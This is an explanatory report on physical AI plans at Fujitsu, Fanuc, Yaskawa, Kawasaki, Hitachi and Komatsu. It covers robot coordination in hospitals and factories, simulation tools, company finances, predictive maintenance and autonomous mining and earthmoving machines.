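Suppose a doctor orders an urgent blood test for a patient on the fifth floor. Once a nurse has drawn the blood, the records system sends the platform a job to collect the sample and deliver it to the basement laboratory within 15 minutes. One robot is two minutes away but needs five minutes to finish another delivery. A second robot, from a different maker, is free and four minutes away. The planning software picks the second because it can reach the sample in four minutes rather than seven. If the trip to the laboratory then takes six minutes, the sample arrives ten minutes after the job was sent.

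Before the robot sets off, the simulation might predict a crowd around the main lifts during visiting hours and send the robot to the service lift instead. The platform translates the job into commands that this make of robot accepts and calls the lift. The robot's own software controls steering and braking. When a technician takes the sample out, the robot reports the delivery and the records system marks the sample as received. If the lift breaks down halfway through, the platform has to find another route or alert a porter.

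Little of this needs a large AI model. Choosing the nearest free robot is an ordinary optimisation problem, and learned models would mainly help with predicting how people will move and dealing with obstacles. The harder part is probably getting the records system, the lift and two makes of robot to exchange reliable information.

Some hospitals already use transport robots. Toyota's *Coexistence With the In-Hospital Transport Robot Potaro* reports that 24 of its robots have moved medicines, specimens and other items around Toyota Memorial Hospital since May 2023. Toyota makes the robots and runs the hospital, so it didn't need agreement from rival makers. Fujitsu's proposal would have to work in hospitals where no single company controls both.

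Fujitsu also wants robots to receive outpatients and show them where to go. Yasuhiko Hashimoto, Kawasaki's president, described a broader "hospital one-stop solution" that would connect every stage of a patient's visit, including surgery and aftercare.

In factories, the platform would plan production as a whole and let machines adapt to conditions on the floor. If a delivery of castings arrived late, for example, the platform could bring another order forward and give the robots different work. For shops and warehouses, Fujitsu proposes to base delivery plans on current sales and stock figures and have robots move the goods to follow those plans.

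### How an earlier shared interface fared

Open-RMF (the Robotics Middleware Framework), an open-source project built on ROS 2, is an earlier attempt to get different makers' robots to share a building. It grew out of work for hospitals in Singapore. An integrator writes an adapter for each maker's fleet, and the adapter reports the robots' positions and planned routes. If two robots are due in the same narrow corridor at the same time, the software reroutes one of them or makes it wait. Other adapters connect the doors and lifts.

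Panasonic built a commercial product on it. Panasonic's *Fleet Management System (FMS) for Delivery Robots*, an undated Japanese sales leaflet, advertises connections to many kinds of robots, including those made by other companies, and lists four hospitals, one airport and two libraries where the technology has been in real use. It does not give the number of robots or makers at each site, but seven working sites are still good evidence that mixed fleets are practical.

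Open-RMF did not become the only common interface, however. Germany's car industry has its own, VDA 5050, for driverless vehicles in factories, and the American robotics group MassRobotics has published another. Connecting robots also still takes custom work, judging by Panasonic's leaflet, which also promotes the company's skill in designing routes and its status as an integrator that passed the Singapore government's tests.

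Fujitsu's problem is harder in one respect. Nearly all delivery robots have a position, a route and a destination, so it is fairly simple to describe their work in a common way. A welding arm and an arm that fits cables have much less in common, and a shared interface that covered only what all arms can do might leave out the functions that led a customer to choose a particular arm. Hospital deliveries therefore look like the easiest of Fujitsu's three uses, and full coordination of a mixed factory looks like the hardest.

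### What each company would contribute

Fujitsu would supply the business software, the computing and the links between systems. In a presentation in May, Fujitsu (2026) listed its HOPE series of electronic medical records among its strengths in healthcare. In hospitals that use HOPE, the hospital example would begin in software Fujitsu already supplies. Kenji Yamaguchi, Fanuc's president, said he wanted to combine Fanuc's robots with Fujitsu's AI platform to make a system that people of all skill levels could use. The platform includes Takane, a large language model for businesses. Takane could plausibly turn a worker's request into a job for the planning software, though neither company has explained its role.

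The robot makers would contribute their control technology and, Fujitsu hopes, data from real workplaces. Fanuc said in its own statement that it was exploring joint use of Fujitsu's AI infrastructure. Fanuc is interested in factories, where Tokita wants to connect everything from production planning to maintenance. Yaskawa offers a robot with built-in Nvidia GPUs, and Kawasaki offers long experience with robots and the resulting data. None of the three singled out warehouses in its comments.

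The makers also have other partners. Three days before the Fujitsu announcement, SoftBank (2026) reported that Yaskawa had used SoftBank's GPU cloud to develop a robot system that handles soft, flexible objects. Fanuc works with Google as well as Nvidia. If the talks with Fujitsu fail, Yaskawa and Fanuc could continue their work on physical AI without Fujitsu.

Some of the wording also suggests that Fujitsu is holding separate talks with each company rather than running one project with all three. Fanuc's statement is about its discussions with Fujitsu and does not mention Yaskawa or Kawasaki. The Japanese text of the announcement, Fujitsu's *富士通が、ファナック、安川電機、川崎重工業の各社と、NVIDIAの技術を取り入れたフィジカルAIの社会実装に向けた事業検討を開始* (2026), quotes Hashimoto as hoping for synergies for "both companies" (両社), meaning Kawasaki and Fujitsu. Only Ogawa of Yaskawa spoke of working "together with all of you". This matters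 because Fujitsu could build a hospital service with Kawasaki alone, but a common robot interface would need competitors to accept the same specification.

### How the plan extends the 2025 partnership with Nvidia

The talks grew out of an agreement between Fujitsu and Nvidia. Fujitsu (2025) announced in October 2025 that the two companies would develop computing infrastructure and a platform for AI agents, programs that use AI models to carry out tasks in several steps. They would target healthcare, manufacturing and robotics. TelcoNews reported at the time that they also planned to recruit partners, develop example uses and promote physical AI.

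The first result, Kozuchi Physical AI 1.0, came in December 2025 and had more to do with offices than with robots. Fujitsu (2025) offered trial versions of its two main functions. One was a framework for combining AI agents in confidential business workflows, using Nvidia's NIM software, a set of ready-packaged AI services. The other, I-Connect007 reported, was a set of agents based on Takane that help purchasing departments. Fujitsu had built something similar for hospitals before the agreement: an "orchestrator" agent, announced in August, that coordinates specialised healthcare agents from Fujitsu and other companies (Fujitsu, 2025).

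Fujitsu therefore came to the July talks with software for coordinating agents in office work or hospital administration, and with research on coordinating robots. It lacked industrial robots and the controllers to run them, which the three makers could supply.

### What "sovereign" and "open" mean here

Fujitsu said it is building a "sovereign" platform because cyberattacks, system-wide failures and leaks of confidential information become more likely as robots work with more equipment. "Sovereign" here seems to mean that customers keep control of their data and can keep their operations running. Fujitsu did not say where the data would be stored, who could inspect or change the software, or whether a customer could replace Nvidia's components with another company's.

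The meaning of "open" is just as uncertain. In English, Fujitsu promised an open platform "for participating companies and research institutions". In Japanese, it said it would provide the platform together with (と共に) companies and institutions that support the idea, which gives them a more active part. In neither version did Fujitsu promise open-source code or a published specification, or address fees or who would approve changes. The platform could be one that any robot maker may use freely, or one that Fujitsu owns and lets approved partners connect to.

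The translation also makes the plan for a standard sound more formal than it is. The English text says "standardization" where the Japanese has 共通化 (*kyōtsūka*), which means making something common or shared, rather than 標準化 (*hyōjunka*), the usual word for standardisation. The Japanese government uses both words in the Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ* ("Main policy package under the AI robotics strategy"), which supports common standards for robot interfaces, data formats and safety arguments. Fujitsu's plan fits that policy well, but Fujitsu did not name a standards body or say it would submit its interfaces to one.

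Data could be the hardest issue to settle. Fujitsu wants to use "high-quality on-site data", but a recording of a production line can reveal how a manufacturer makes its products. The robot makers also compete for the same customers. Fujitsu has not said who would own the recordings or whether one maker could train its models on data from another's robots.

### Progress since July

The July talks were exploratory, and the companies had not decided whether to form a joint venture. They did not describe the "first phase" they expected later in 2026, so it could be anything from a working trial to a signed agreement. Fujitsu promised to draw up a roadmap for technology and business development but set no date for it. Its first technical step was to study closely the technologies each company already had, which suggests design work had barely begun.

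As of early December 2026, the companies were not known to have published a roadmap or specification for the shared platform, demonstrated it or found a customer for it. Nor were they known to have announced the start of the first phase, with less than four weeks of the year left. They may have given updates at results briefings or trade fairs that drew little attention, and a few months of silence is not unusual for talks between large companies.

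## What AI robots do Fanuc and Yaskawa already offer?

Fanuc and Yaskawa were already selling robots for use with AI before Huang came to Tokyo. Fanuc opened its ordinary robots so that customers can connect an AI computer of their choice. Yaskawa built a separate range, MOTOMAN NEXT, with an Nvidia GPU inside the controller. Much of what the two companies have shown in public is not yet a product, though, and the table sorts it by stage.

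| Stage | Fanuc | Yaskawa |
|---|---|---|
| On sale | Robots of all sizes with ROS 2 and Python support; simulation software | Seven MOTOMAN NEXT arms and their controller |
| In use or on trial | More than 1,000 robots shipped for uses related to physical AI, most of which were still trials in July 2026 | About 100 projects in medicine and food; a warehouse trial with SoftBank; Yaskawa's own factory |
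| Demonstrations and development tests | Folding T-shirts, fitting a flexible cable, avoiding people, picking parts from a handwritten order | Putting a smartphone in an office outbox, handling flexible objects, planning its own work with a Google model |

### How Fanuc opened its controllers

In April 2025, Fanuc added Python support to its R-50iA controller, according to Fanuc's *News List*. In December, it published its ROS 2 driver, which works with arms that lift from 3 kilograms to 2.3 tonnes, according to Fanuc's *ROBOT New Technology*. A customer who wants to try AI therefore doesn't have to buy a special robot.

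Fanuc published the source code of the driver but not of the motion-control software behind it. A start-up or university can write AI for a Fanuc arm but still needs a Fanuc controller to move it. Fanuc explained its commercial reasoning to investors in its *Q&A Summary of the Telephone Conference on Financial Results* (January 2026). By selling robots with everything from the controller to the software, it hopes to supply the infrastructure on which others develop physical AI.

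Fanuc showed its first applications at the International Robot Exhibition in Tokyo in December 2025. One robot followed spoken commands, one moved out of people's way, one tightened screws on moving parts, and a pair of arms fitted a flexible cable. The AI ran on Nvidia's Jetson computers and other AI hardware. By May 2026 Fanuc had moved the robot that avoids people from an older Jetson to the Jetson Thor T5000, which it said gave the system more than 7.5 times the computing power. Fanuc did not report how much faster the robot now reacts to a person.

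In March 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that Fanuc, Yaskawa and two European competitors, ABB Robotics and KUKA, were all building Omniverse and Isaac into their simulation software and Jetson modules into their controllers. That month, FANUC America (2026) described its part as something the company "will" do across its range.

### Testing a robot cell before installing it

The simulator is probably the most immediately useful part of Fanuc's work with Nvidia, because it helps even customers whose robots follow ordinary programs. Fanuc had its own simulation software, ROBOGUIDE, which calculates the arm's movements with the same algorithms as the real controller. Nvidia's Isaac Sim adds realistic surroundings, simulated cameras and physics. In December 2025, engineers could import finished movements from one program into the other. In May, Fanuc (2026) announced a live connection between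 the two.

Suppose a manufacturer wants a robot arm to take castings out of a bin and load them into a machine tool. Its engineers first build the robot cell, meaning the arm and the equipment around it, in Isaac Sim, using a ready-made 3D model of the Fanuc robot. They then move the simulated arm with a teach pendant, the handheld unit that operators use to control and program a real arm. ROBOGUIDE runs in the background and calculates how the real controller would respond.

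The engineers write the program, run it and check whether the arm can reach everything, whether it hits anything and how long each cycle takes. If the machine tool needs a casting every 10 seconds and the arm takes 12, they can try a shorter path or a different arm before installing a robot.

The engineers simulate the bin in ROBOGUIDE, which runs PhysX, one of Nvidia's physics engines, in the background to drop the simulated castings into a random heap. ROBOGUIDE's 3D vision system finds their positions, and the arm tries to lift one out. If that casting is stuck under another, the system selects a different one. The engineers can test whether the gripper suits the job without repeatedly emptying and refilling a real bin.

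Fanuc wrote that the connection gives simulated robots the same paths and cycle times as real ones, "removing the sim-to-real gap". This is believable for the arm's own movements, since the real control algorithms produce them. It is much less believable for the castings, because somebody has to estimate their friction and weight, and the announcement includes no comparison of simulated and real picks. The bin-picking test also does not need a learned robot policy, since a vision system could locate the parts and a conventional program could fetch them.

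### Folding a T-shirt with two arms

A learned policy did control the robots in another Fanuc demonstration, at the company's new-product show in May 2026. Two CRX collaborative robot arms, which are designed to work near people, folded T-shirts. A shirt changes shape whenever a gripper touches it, so a fixed series of positions would soon stop matching the cloth.

An operator folded shirts using the CRX robots, and the system learned by imitating those examples. Cameras then showed the system how a shirt lay on the table, Nvidia's GR00T N generated the next movements during folding, and Fanuc's conventional motion control carried them out. Fanuc says movements learned by imitation used to look jerky, and that its motion control made them smooth.

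Fanuc gave no success rate, folding time or number of training examples, so the demonstration shows only that the method can work on a prepared stand. A laundry or clothing factory would want to know how often the arms fail on a shirt of a different size or fabric. On its Fanuc Open Platform website, the company fairly describes its use of imitation learning as a "proof of concept" and says it has "begun testing" the method.

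### How MOTOMAN NEXT divides the work

At an investor seminar in February 2026, Yaskawa described MOTOMAN NEXT, launched about two years earlier, as an autonomous robot. The AI computer is built into the product and shares the controller cabinet with a second computer.

The first is the autonomous control unit. It runs Linux on an Nvidia Jetson Orin NX, a small module with an ordinary processor and a GPU, according to USA Automation's *MOTOMAN NEXT*. Developers install their programs on it in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. AI models on the GPU use sensor data about the surroundings to write a program of movements. The second computer, the robot control unit, drives the servomotors in the arm's joints.

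If the robot had to pick up a bottle, for example, the autonomous control unit would find the bottle in the camera image, choose a grip and plan a path around any obstacles. The robot control unit would then make the joints follow that path accurately. A developer can in principle replace the AI program without changing the software that drives the motors. Yaskawa regards accurate motor control as its main strength, and this design lets the company keep handling that part itself.

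Yaskawa says it developed the AI models itself, but it has also used Nvidia's. In late 2024, Madison Huang reported in a post on Nvidia's blog, *Japan's Market Innovators Bring Physical AI to Industries With NVIDIA AI*, that Yaskawa was using FoundationPose, which estimates an object's position and orientation from camera data. The model outputs three numbers for position and three for orientation, and a path planner needs both sets to bring the gripper in at the right angle. Yaskawa also worked with Isaac Sim and with Isaac Manipulator, Nvidia's software for robot arms. Yaskawa's *Physical AI* describes a simulator for testing such AI programs in a virtual cell before they reach the real controller.

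Yaskawa's AI-powered platform includes seven arms, two of them collaborative, with payloads of 4 to 35 kilograms, according to Modern Machine Shop's *Yaskawa AI-Powered Robot Platform Features Autonomous Adaptivity*. The range is far narrower than Fanuc's and excludes the large robots that carry car bodies.

In February Yaskawa counted about 100 projects under way with MOTOMAN NEXT in medicine and food. It described them as steps towards practical use but did not say how many were trials and how many were finished installations. At a trade fair near Nagoya in June, Yaskawa (2026) presented examples from assembly and packing. It also uses the robots in its Robot Factory 5 in Kitakyushu, which makes robots and servomotors and went into full operation in July 2026. Yaskawa writes that AI robots there do work that used to depend on people, and that they record data as they do it. Factory use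 is better evidence than a trade-fair stand, although a manufacturer has reasons to use its own robots that an outside customer would not have.

The built-in GPU is small for the newest robot policies. Orin NX belongs to the generation before Jetson Thor, and in Nvidia's tests even the largest Thor module was barely fast enough to run the Cosmos 3 Edge policy. An Orin NX can recognise parts and plan paths, but a policy the size of Cosmos 3 Edge would very probably have to run on another computer.

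### Yaskawa's trials with SoftBank

SoftBank wants to provide that other computer. It argued in March 2026 that a single robot cannot do all the calculations that physical AI requires, and that a distant data centre adds delays that vary from moment to moment. It proposes to use AI-RAN, its system for running AI on a mobile phone network's computing equipment, which is much closer to the robot. SoftBank has a commercial interest in this solution, and a factory could use a workstation instead. A robot that works in many offices or shops might have more use for the network.

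The two companies tried the idea in one of SoftBank's logistics warehouses, using a robot to pick up objects and put them in the right place. SoftBank's *Bringing Physical AI to the Field* (2026) describes a system with two AI models. A vision-language model, running on the network's computers, interprets the job and splits it into steps. A vision-language-action model turns each step into movements. To pack an order, for instance, the first model might produce the steps "pick up the phone" and "place it in the box", and the second would guide the arm through each.

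People no longer have to program each grasp in such a system, but the motor control stays conventional. SoftBank concluded that the robots could pick and place objects in a "flexible and highly accurate" way. It is not known to have published the share of successful picks or the number of picks per hour, both of which a warehouse manager would need.

The partnership dates from December 2025, when SoftBank (2025) announced that it would combine AI-RAN with Yaskawa's robots, starting with offices. SoftBank reported that at the International Robot Exhibition that week, a MOTOMAN NEXT arm put a smartphone in an outbox on instructions from AI in the network. The task is trivial for a robot arm, but SoftBank told The Robot Report that the companies wanted to show that one robot could do various office jobs.

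Their latest project, announced three days before the Fujitsu talks, is a system for handling flexible objects, and it concerns how such robots learn. SoftBank's *AI Data Center GPU Cloud Supports the Learning Loop for Physical AI* describes a single tool that covers every step from recording data to running the physical robot. Nvidia cooperated in the project. Yaskawa (2026) called the work a validation, and the companies did not present it as a product. During Huang's visit, Nvidia said that SoftBank would work with partners such as Yaskawa using Cosmos and GR00T.

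### Both companies also work with Google

Neither manufacturer has committed exclusively to Nvidia's AI models. In May, two months before the Tokyo announcements, Fanuc partnered with Google, which makes its own AI chips and robot models. That month, Fanuc (2026) presented an AI agent built with Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses. The agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, recognises the objects and operates several robots as one cell. In the demonstration, it read a handwritten order form and picked the matching set of parts (SEISANZAI Japan, *FANUC announces partnership with Google to accelerate deployment of physical AI robot systems*, 2026).

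The agreement goes further than a demonstration. Fanuc said that all its robots would work with Flowstate, a development program from Google's robotics company Intrinsic, and that it had joined a programme for testing Google DeepMind's robot models before general release. The Next Web's *Google is doing to factory robots what Android did to phones* compares Fanuc to Samsung, since both make hardware that runs Google's software. For now, the comparison overstates Fanuc's reliance on Google, because its robots work without Gemini, while Samsung's phones depend on Android.

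Yaskawa announced its own Google project on 15 July, the day before it appeared beside Huang. Yaskawa's *MOTOMAN NEXT AI Robot's Agentic Robot System Powered by Gemini Robotics* (2026) introduces a system in which a Google DeepMind model, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, assesses the conditions on site and plans the procedure, and the MOTOMAN NEXT robot carries it out. The robot's controller has an Nvidia GPU as standard.

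### Orders, sales and investment

Fanuc told investors in January that it had received orders for more than 1,000 CRX robots after announcing its physical AI plans at the December exhibition. It also had inquiries about projects involving several thousand more. By May it had shipped over 1,000 robots for applications related to physical AI. Fanuc reported in April that the larger projects were "steadily" turning into orders, mostly from big customers, because deploying such systems takes expertise and preparation. For smaller companies, it is developing ready-made packages with system integrators.

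These numbers are small for Fanuc, which has 1.1 million robots installed worldwide, according to The Next Web. If a CRX sold for 5 million yen (an assumed price), 1,000 of them would bring in 5 billion yen. That is about 0.6% of Fanuc's total sales of 857.8 billion yen for the year to March 2026, as reported in its annual results statement, *2026年3月期 決算短信* (2026). It would be a larger share of robot sales alone, because total sales also include machine-tool controls, machine tools and servicing.

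The count also doesn't measure how many robots a learned model controls. Fanuc said in April that it does not track how many units it sold purely because of physical AI, and that customers had other reasons for some of the orders. Fanuc also uses the term broadly. In January it said that a major use of physical AI was to design and test a whole production system in simulation. A robot bought for that purpose might follow an entirely conventional program.

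Fanuc's president, Yamaguchi, said in Fujitsu's July announcement that Fanuc had "already begun practical utilization" of physical AI. Two weeks later, Fanuc told investors that "most implementations are still at the trial stage". Both statements can be true, but the second better describes the typical customer. Fanuc expects demand to expand greatly "not so far from now" but gave no figure or year.

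Fanuc's record orders are weak evidence of demand for its AI robots. Orders for all products rose 37% from a year earlier to 281.9 billion yen in April to June 2026, according to Chiang's *Fanuc raises fiscal 2026 outlook as costs and supply bottlenecks weigh on profits* (2026). Fanuc attributed the surge in its factory automation business, which includes controls for machine tools, to customers in the chip, AI server, electric vehicle and humanoid robot parts industries. Some customers also ordered early because deliveries were slow. AI is therefore helping Fanuc, but probably more by creating work for machine tools than by controlling its robots.

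Fanuc said in July that it could already make more robots than it was selling, and that the case for new investment came mainly from factory automation. It said it would consider new buildings for robots if physical AI pushed demand above its forecast. It gave investors no separate figure for investment in AI robots.

Yaskawa's *Mid-term Business Plan "Dash 35"* (May 2026) gives targets for its robot business as a whole. Yaskawa's financial years end in February, so 2025 means the year to February 2026.

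| Yaskawa's robotics business | 2025 (result) | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (target) | 2029 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, billion yen | 247 | 240 | 250 | 290 |
| Operating profit, billion yen | 20.4 | 21 | 26 | 45 |
| Profit margin | 8.3% | 8.8% | 10.4% | 15.5% |

One of the plan's two main aims is to create new markets for physical AI, yet Yaskawa expects robot revenue to fall slightly this year and barely grow by 2027. Some of the fall is because the forecast assumes a stronger yen. Most of the growth would come in the plan's last two years, and even then revenue would be only 5 billion yen above the 285 billion Yaskawa once planned for 2025. It missed that target by 13%, which is a reason to treat the new one with caution.

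Yaskawa intends to invest 250 billion yen over the four years, 130 billion in buildings and equipment and 120 billion in what it calls strategic investments. This covers the whole company, including its motor business. The plan contains no sales figure, unit target or budget for MOTOMAN NEXT, and it still lists developing advanced products for AI robotics among the company's unsolved problems. Yaskawa is also preparing for humanoid robots. It bought the start-up Tokyo Robotics in 2025 and is developing motorised joints that it plans to use in both MOTOMAN NEXT and humanoids, and may later sell to other humanoid makers.

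## What are Kawasaki, Hitachi and Komatsu doing with AI?

Kawasaki, Hitachi and Komatsu want to use AI beyond the factory, in hospitals, on railways, in buildings and on construction sites. They control much less of the surroundings there than in a factory, where engineers can bolt a robot to the floor, fence it off and arrange for parts to arrive in order. They have dealt with this differently. Kawasaki has robots that carry things around hospitals and wants to move on to nursing and surgery. Hitachi's software mostly gives advice, and people carry out the repairs. Komatsu put its first driverless vehicles in mines, where the owner can keep everyone else off the roads, and has only recently moved on to machines that dig.

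### Kawasaki's centre in San Jose

Kawasaki's July talks with Fujitsu extended an existing partnership that also included Nvidia. On 22 May 2026, Kawasaki announced a joint development base in San Jose, California, with Fujitsu, Nvidia, Microsoft and the chipmaker Analog Devices, according to CCStartup's *Kawasaki Heavy ties up with Nvidia on physical AI* (2026). The partners will start with healthcare and mobility.

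Kawasaki's shares rose by as much as 12% on the news. Fanuc gained 8% and Yaskawa 5.9%, though neither is a partner in the centre, so investors were probably investing in physical AI in general. They had few details about the centre. *Kawasaki Heavy, Nvidia plan Silicon Valley robotics center, Nikkei reports* (Lahiri, 2026) gives no budget, staff number or opening date.

The first showcase is Corleo, a four-legged machine that a person rides like a horse. Kawasaki is still developing Corleo and plans to use Nvidia's simulation technology for it. Simulation suits walking machines because they fall often while their control software is learning. Developers usually train such software by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries movements, receives a score for staying upright and moving forward, and adjusts its parameters to raise the score. In simulation, developers can run thousands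 of copies at once on slopes, gravel and steps without damaging a real machine.

If Kawasaki uses this method for Corleo, its engineers will have to vary the rider as well as the ground, because a 100-kilogram rider leaning back on a slope affects the machine's balance very differently from a 50-kilogram rider leaning forward.

### Hospital robots in use and planned

Kawasaki has three hospital robots. FORRO is a wheeled robot that carries medicines and specimens. Nyokkey has two arms on a wheeled base, so it can pick things up as well as move them. NURABOT is a nursing assistant that Kawasaki developed with the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn, which began testing it at a hospital in Taichung in 2025.

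Nvidia describes these robots as part of what Kawasaki already provides to hospitals, and the new AI functions as plans. Kawasaki intends to develop surgical support functions, nursing assistants and transport robots with Nvidia's GR00T, Cosmos, Isaac for Healthcare and Holoscan. Isaac for Healthcare is a set of tools for simulating and training medical robots. Holoscan, which runs on Nvidia's IGX computers, processes data from cameras and medical instruments as it arrives. Nvidia gives no dates for any of the functions.

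Of the three kinds of work, transport is the easiest place to introduce learned models because a robot can usually stop safely when something goes wrong. A delivery robot that cannot identify an obstacle can wait in the corridor, and the worst result is usually a late delivery. A robot helping a patient out of bed cannot safely stop or let go halfway. In surgery, an instrument may be holding tissue when the software fails, and freezing could be as harmful as moving.

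Kawasaki already makes surgical robots through Medicaroid, its joint venture with the medical testing company Sysmex. Medicaroid's hinotori robot, whose instruments a surgeon controls from a console, received approval in Japan in 2020. Nvidia does not specify what kind of "surgical support" Kawasaki has in mind for AI. It might only label an organ on the surgeon's screen, or it might hold the camera steady or move an instrument by itself. A regulator would probably treat these functions very differently.

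Outside healthcare, Nvidia lists shipbuilding, transportation, aerospace and energy as fields where Kawasaki is applying its technology, but does not describe a project in any of them.

### How Hitachi turns sensor data into maintenance advice

HMAX is Hitachi's range of AI services for infrastructure in mobility, energy and industry. In September 2025, Hitachi (2025) announced a global "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a data centre built for AI, and gave HMAX as its leading example of physical AI. Hitachi, like Nvidia, uses "physical AI" broadly. At the CES trade show in January 2026, the marketing chief of Hitachi America counted electrical transformers, signalling systems and bioreactors as physical AI (Digital Today, 2026). Much of HMAX only finds problems for people to act on.

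A train door shows how maintenance advice of this kind works (the numbers are invented). The door's motor normally draws 2.0 amps as the door closes. Dirt and wear increase the friction, and over eight weeks the current creeps up to 2.4 amps, or 0.05 amps a week. If doors of this type tend to jam at 3.0 amps, this one has about 12 weeks left:

(3.0 − 2.4) ÷ 0.05 = 12

The software can then recommend cleaning the door at the train's next scheduled depot visit, before the door jams with passengers on board. A learned model can go beyond this straight line by combining the current with the temperature, the door's age and the histories of thousands of other doors.

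False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose a railway has 10,000 doors, and 10 of them will fail in the coming week. A model that catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags only 1% of the 9,990 healthy doors would send technicians about 109 warnings, about 100 of them false. Technicians need to see why the model flagged each door, or they will soon ignore the warnings. According to Digital Today, Hitachi told the Japanese outlet ITmedia that rail and energy customers need to be able to trace how an AI system reached a decision, and to stop or change that decision.

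HMAX also uses video to find faults that no sensor measures. Several HMAX products use agents built with Nvidia's VSS (video search and summarization) software, part of Metropolis, to find problems in buildings and rail infrastructure. VSS divides a recording into short clips, and a vision-language model describes each clip in words. Staff can search the descriptions or set up alerts. For example, if a camera on a train filmed a cable hanging near the track, the agent could return the clip and the time, and a technician would decide whether to send a crew.

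Serious faults are rare, so there is little data for training. Hitachi therefore combines real sensor data with synthetic data from Cosmos. This should work better for visible faults, because Cosmos generates video. It can produce many pictures of a cracked rail in rain or low sun, but pictures are not much help in recognising the abnormal vibration of a worn bearing. Hitachi would still need real examples to check that a model trained on synthetic cracks finds actual ones.

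Hitachi also has to work with old equipment. Transformers and trains stay in service for decades, and many have poor digital connections or none, so someone has to fit sensors and find a way to send the data before AI can help. Digital Today explains the method but gives no figures for delays avoided or money saved at any HMAX customer, so its account doesn't show how well the method works.

### How many nines?

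Nvidia's vice president for robotics and edge AI said building management needs "six nines" of reliability, self-driving cars ten and surgical robots fifteen, Digital Today reported. Six nines means a success rate of 99.9999%, or one error in a million.

The article does not explain what counts as one attempt, which makes a huge difference. If a system makes ten decisions a second and each one counts, the requirements work out as follows:

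| Use | Required reliability | Average time between errors |
|---|---|---|
| Building management | Six nines | 28 hours |
| Self-driving cars | Ten nines | 32 years |
| Surgical robots | Fifteen nines | 3.2 million years |

Nvidia proposes running millions of simulated tests before a system goes into service. Even if a system passed them all, that would not be enough for the two stricter uses. When a system passes *n* independent tests without an error, statisticians can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Three million clean tests would support a claim of six nines, but ten nines would take 30 billion and fifteen would take 3 quadrillion. The simulations would also have to represent the real world accurately. For rail signalling or surgery, developers will need other safeguards, such as the human override that Hitachi describes.

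### Was Komatsu part of the July announcements?

Komatsu probably had no part in the July 2026 announcements. News On Japan and TMTPost named it as a prospective member of the Cosmos Coalition, but it is not on Nvidia's list or the identical list in The Next Web.

The two reports that include Komatsu are probably not independent. Both list Hitachi, NEC, Komatsu and Kubota in that order, which suggests they drew on the same earlier story. TMTPost attributed its information to unnamed reports and misnamed Nvidia's new model, Cosmos 3 Edge, as "Cosmos 3-H". News On Japan added that Komatsu was exploring the technology for construction and mining machinery, but named no source.

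Komatsu does not appear to have announced anything about Nvidia or the coalition around 16 July. Komatsu (2026) did not mention Nvidia when it wrote about construction technology at Singapore's Changi Airport on 8 July, or in the quarterly results it published on 29 July. The simplest explanation is a mistake in the story that both outlets used. Komatsu may have discussed membership privately, but there is no good evidence that it intended to join.

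Komatsu is indirectly linked to the coalition through TIER IV, a Japanese self-driving company on Nvidia's list. TIER IV is developing autonomous technology for Komatsu's dump trucks at quarries and civil engineering sites, according to Equipment World's *Komatsu Partners With AIM Intelligent Machines to Automate Bulldozers and Excavators*.

Komatsu also uses a lot of AI without any announced help from Nvidia. In June, Komatsu (2026) described models that predict how long a machine's parts will last and when the machine will need an overhaul, much as HMAX does for trains. Mechanics on several continents can search repair manuals by asking a bot questions in ordinary language. In May the company appointed about 500 employees to find uses for AI in their departments, and it aims to set up a global AI centre from 2027.

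### Driverless trucks in mines

Komatsu has sold driverless mining trucks since 2008. In its Autonomous Haulage System, a central computer sends each truck a route and speed by radio. The truck finds its position by satellite, follows the route, and uses sensors to detect obstacles. Typically, a person operating a shovel loads the truck, which then drives to a crusher or dump, empties its load and returns.

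For driverless trucks, a mine resembles a very large factory cell. The owner builds and maintains the roads, decides who may use them, and can fit all the other vehicles with position trackers. A truck that meets something unexpected can usually brake and wait for help. Conventional software can handle most of this work, which partly explains why driverless trucks reached mines long before learned robot policies reached factories.

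The system's weak point is its reliance on the radio link, since a truck that loses contact with the central computer has to stop. In September 2025, Komatsu signed a multi-year agreement with Applied Intuition, a Californian company that makes software for self-driving vehicles. Komatsu will use Applied Intuition's vehicle operating system and its technology for autonomous haulage and collision avoidance. In the joint announcement, Applied Intuition (2025) argued that mining vehicles need more intelligence on board so that they depend less on connections and cause fewer costly shutdowns.

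The companies called the partnership the most significant technology investment in Komatsu's history, but they did not disclose its price or give a date for the first trucks with the new software.

### Why digging is harder than hauling

Unlike a truck on a road, an excavator changes the ground it works on with every scoop, so its software has to keep measuring the ground and revising its plan. Lowering a patch of land 20 metres long and 10 metres wide by half a metre means removing 100 cubic metres of soil, which takes 125 scoops with a bucket that holds 0.8 cubic metres. The order of the scoops matters, because an excavator that digs in the wrong place first can cut off its own way out or leave no room to load a truck.

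The software also cannot see how hard the ground will push back. A simplified version of a standard formula gives the force F needed to push a blade through soil:

F = w(γd²N₁ + cdN₂)

w is the width of the blade, d is the depth of the cut, γ is the weight of the soil per cubic metre and c is its cohesion, or how strongly it sticks together. N₁ and N₂ depend on the blade's angle and the friction in the soil. If the two terms in brackets are equal at a depth of 10 centimetres, doubling the depth quadruples the first and doubles the second, so the total force triples. A bulldozer with its blade set slightly too deep can spin its tracks or stall.

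A survey measures the shape of the ground but not its cohesion, which can vary over a few metres and change after rain. The formula doesn't work at all if the machine hits a buried boulder. A skilled operator feels the machine strain and lifts the blade a little. Autonomous software has to detect the strain from signals such as hydraulic pressure, engine speed and track slip, and adjust in the same way. On an excavator, it has to coordinate the boom, arm, bucket and rotating cab at the same time.

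Mistakes are also harder to undo. A truck that drifts 20 centimetres on a wide haul road can steer back, but if a bucket digs 20 centimetres too deep under a foundation, someone has to refill the hole and compact the soil. Construction sites also have more people on foot than a mine's haul roads, and their layout changes from week to week.

### From guidance to autonomous digging

Komatsu has automated earthmoving in stages. Its 3D Machine Guidance uses onboard satellite antennas and sensors to show the operator where the machine is relative to the design. Its intelligent Machine Control controls part of the movement, for example by stopping the bucket at the planned surface, but the operator still decides where to dig.

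Komatsu also offers excavators that people operate from a cockpit elsewhere. A notice on Washinmura's site (2026) gives 17 June 2026 as the release date for one such system. Remote operation takes the operator out of danger, but it saves labour only if one person can look after several machines.

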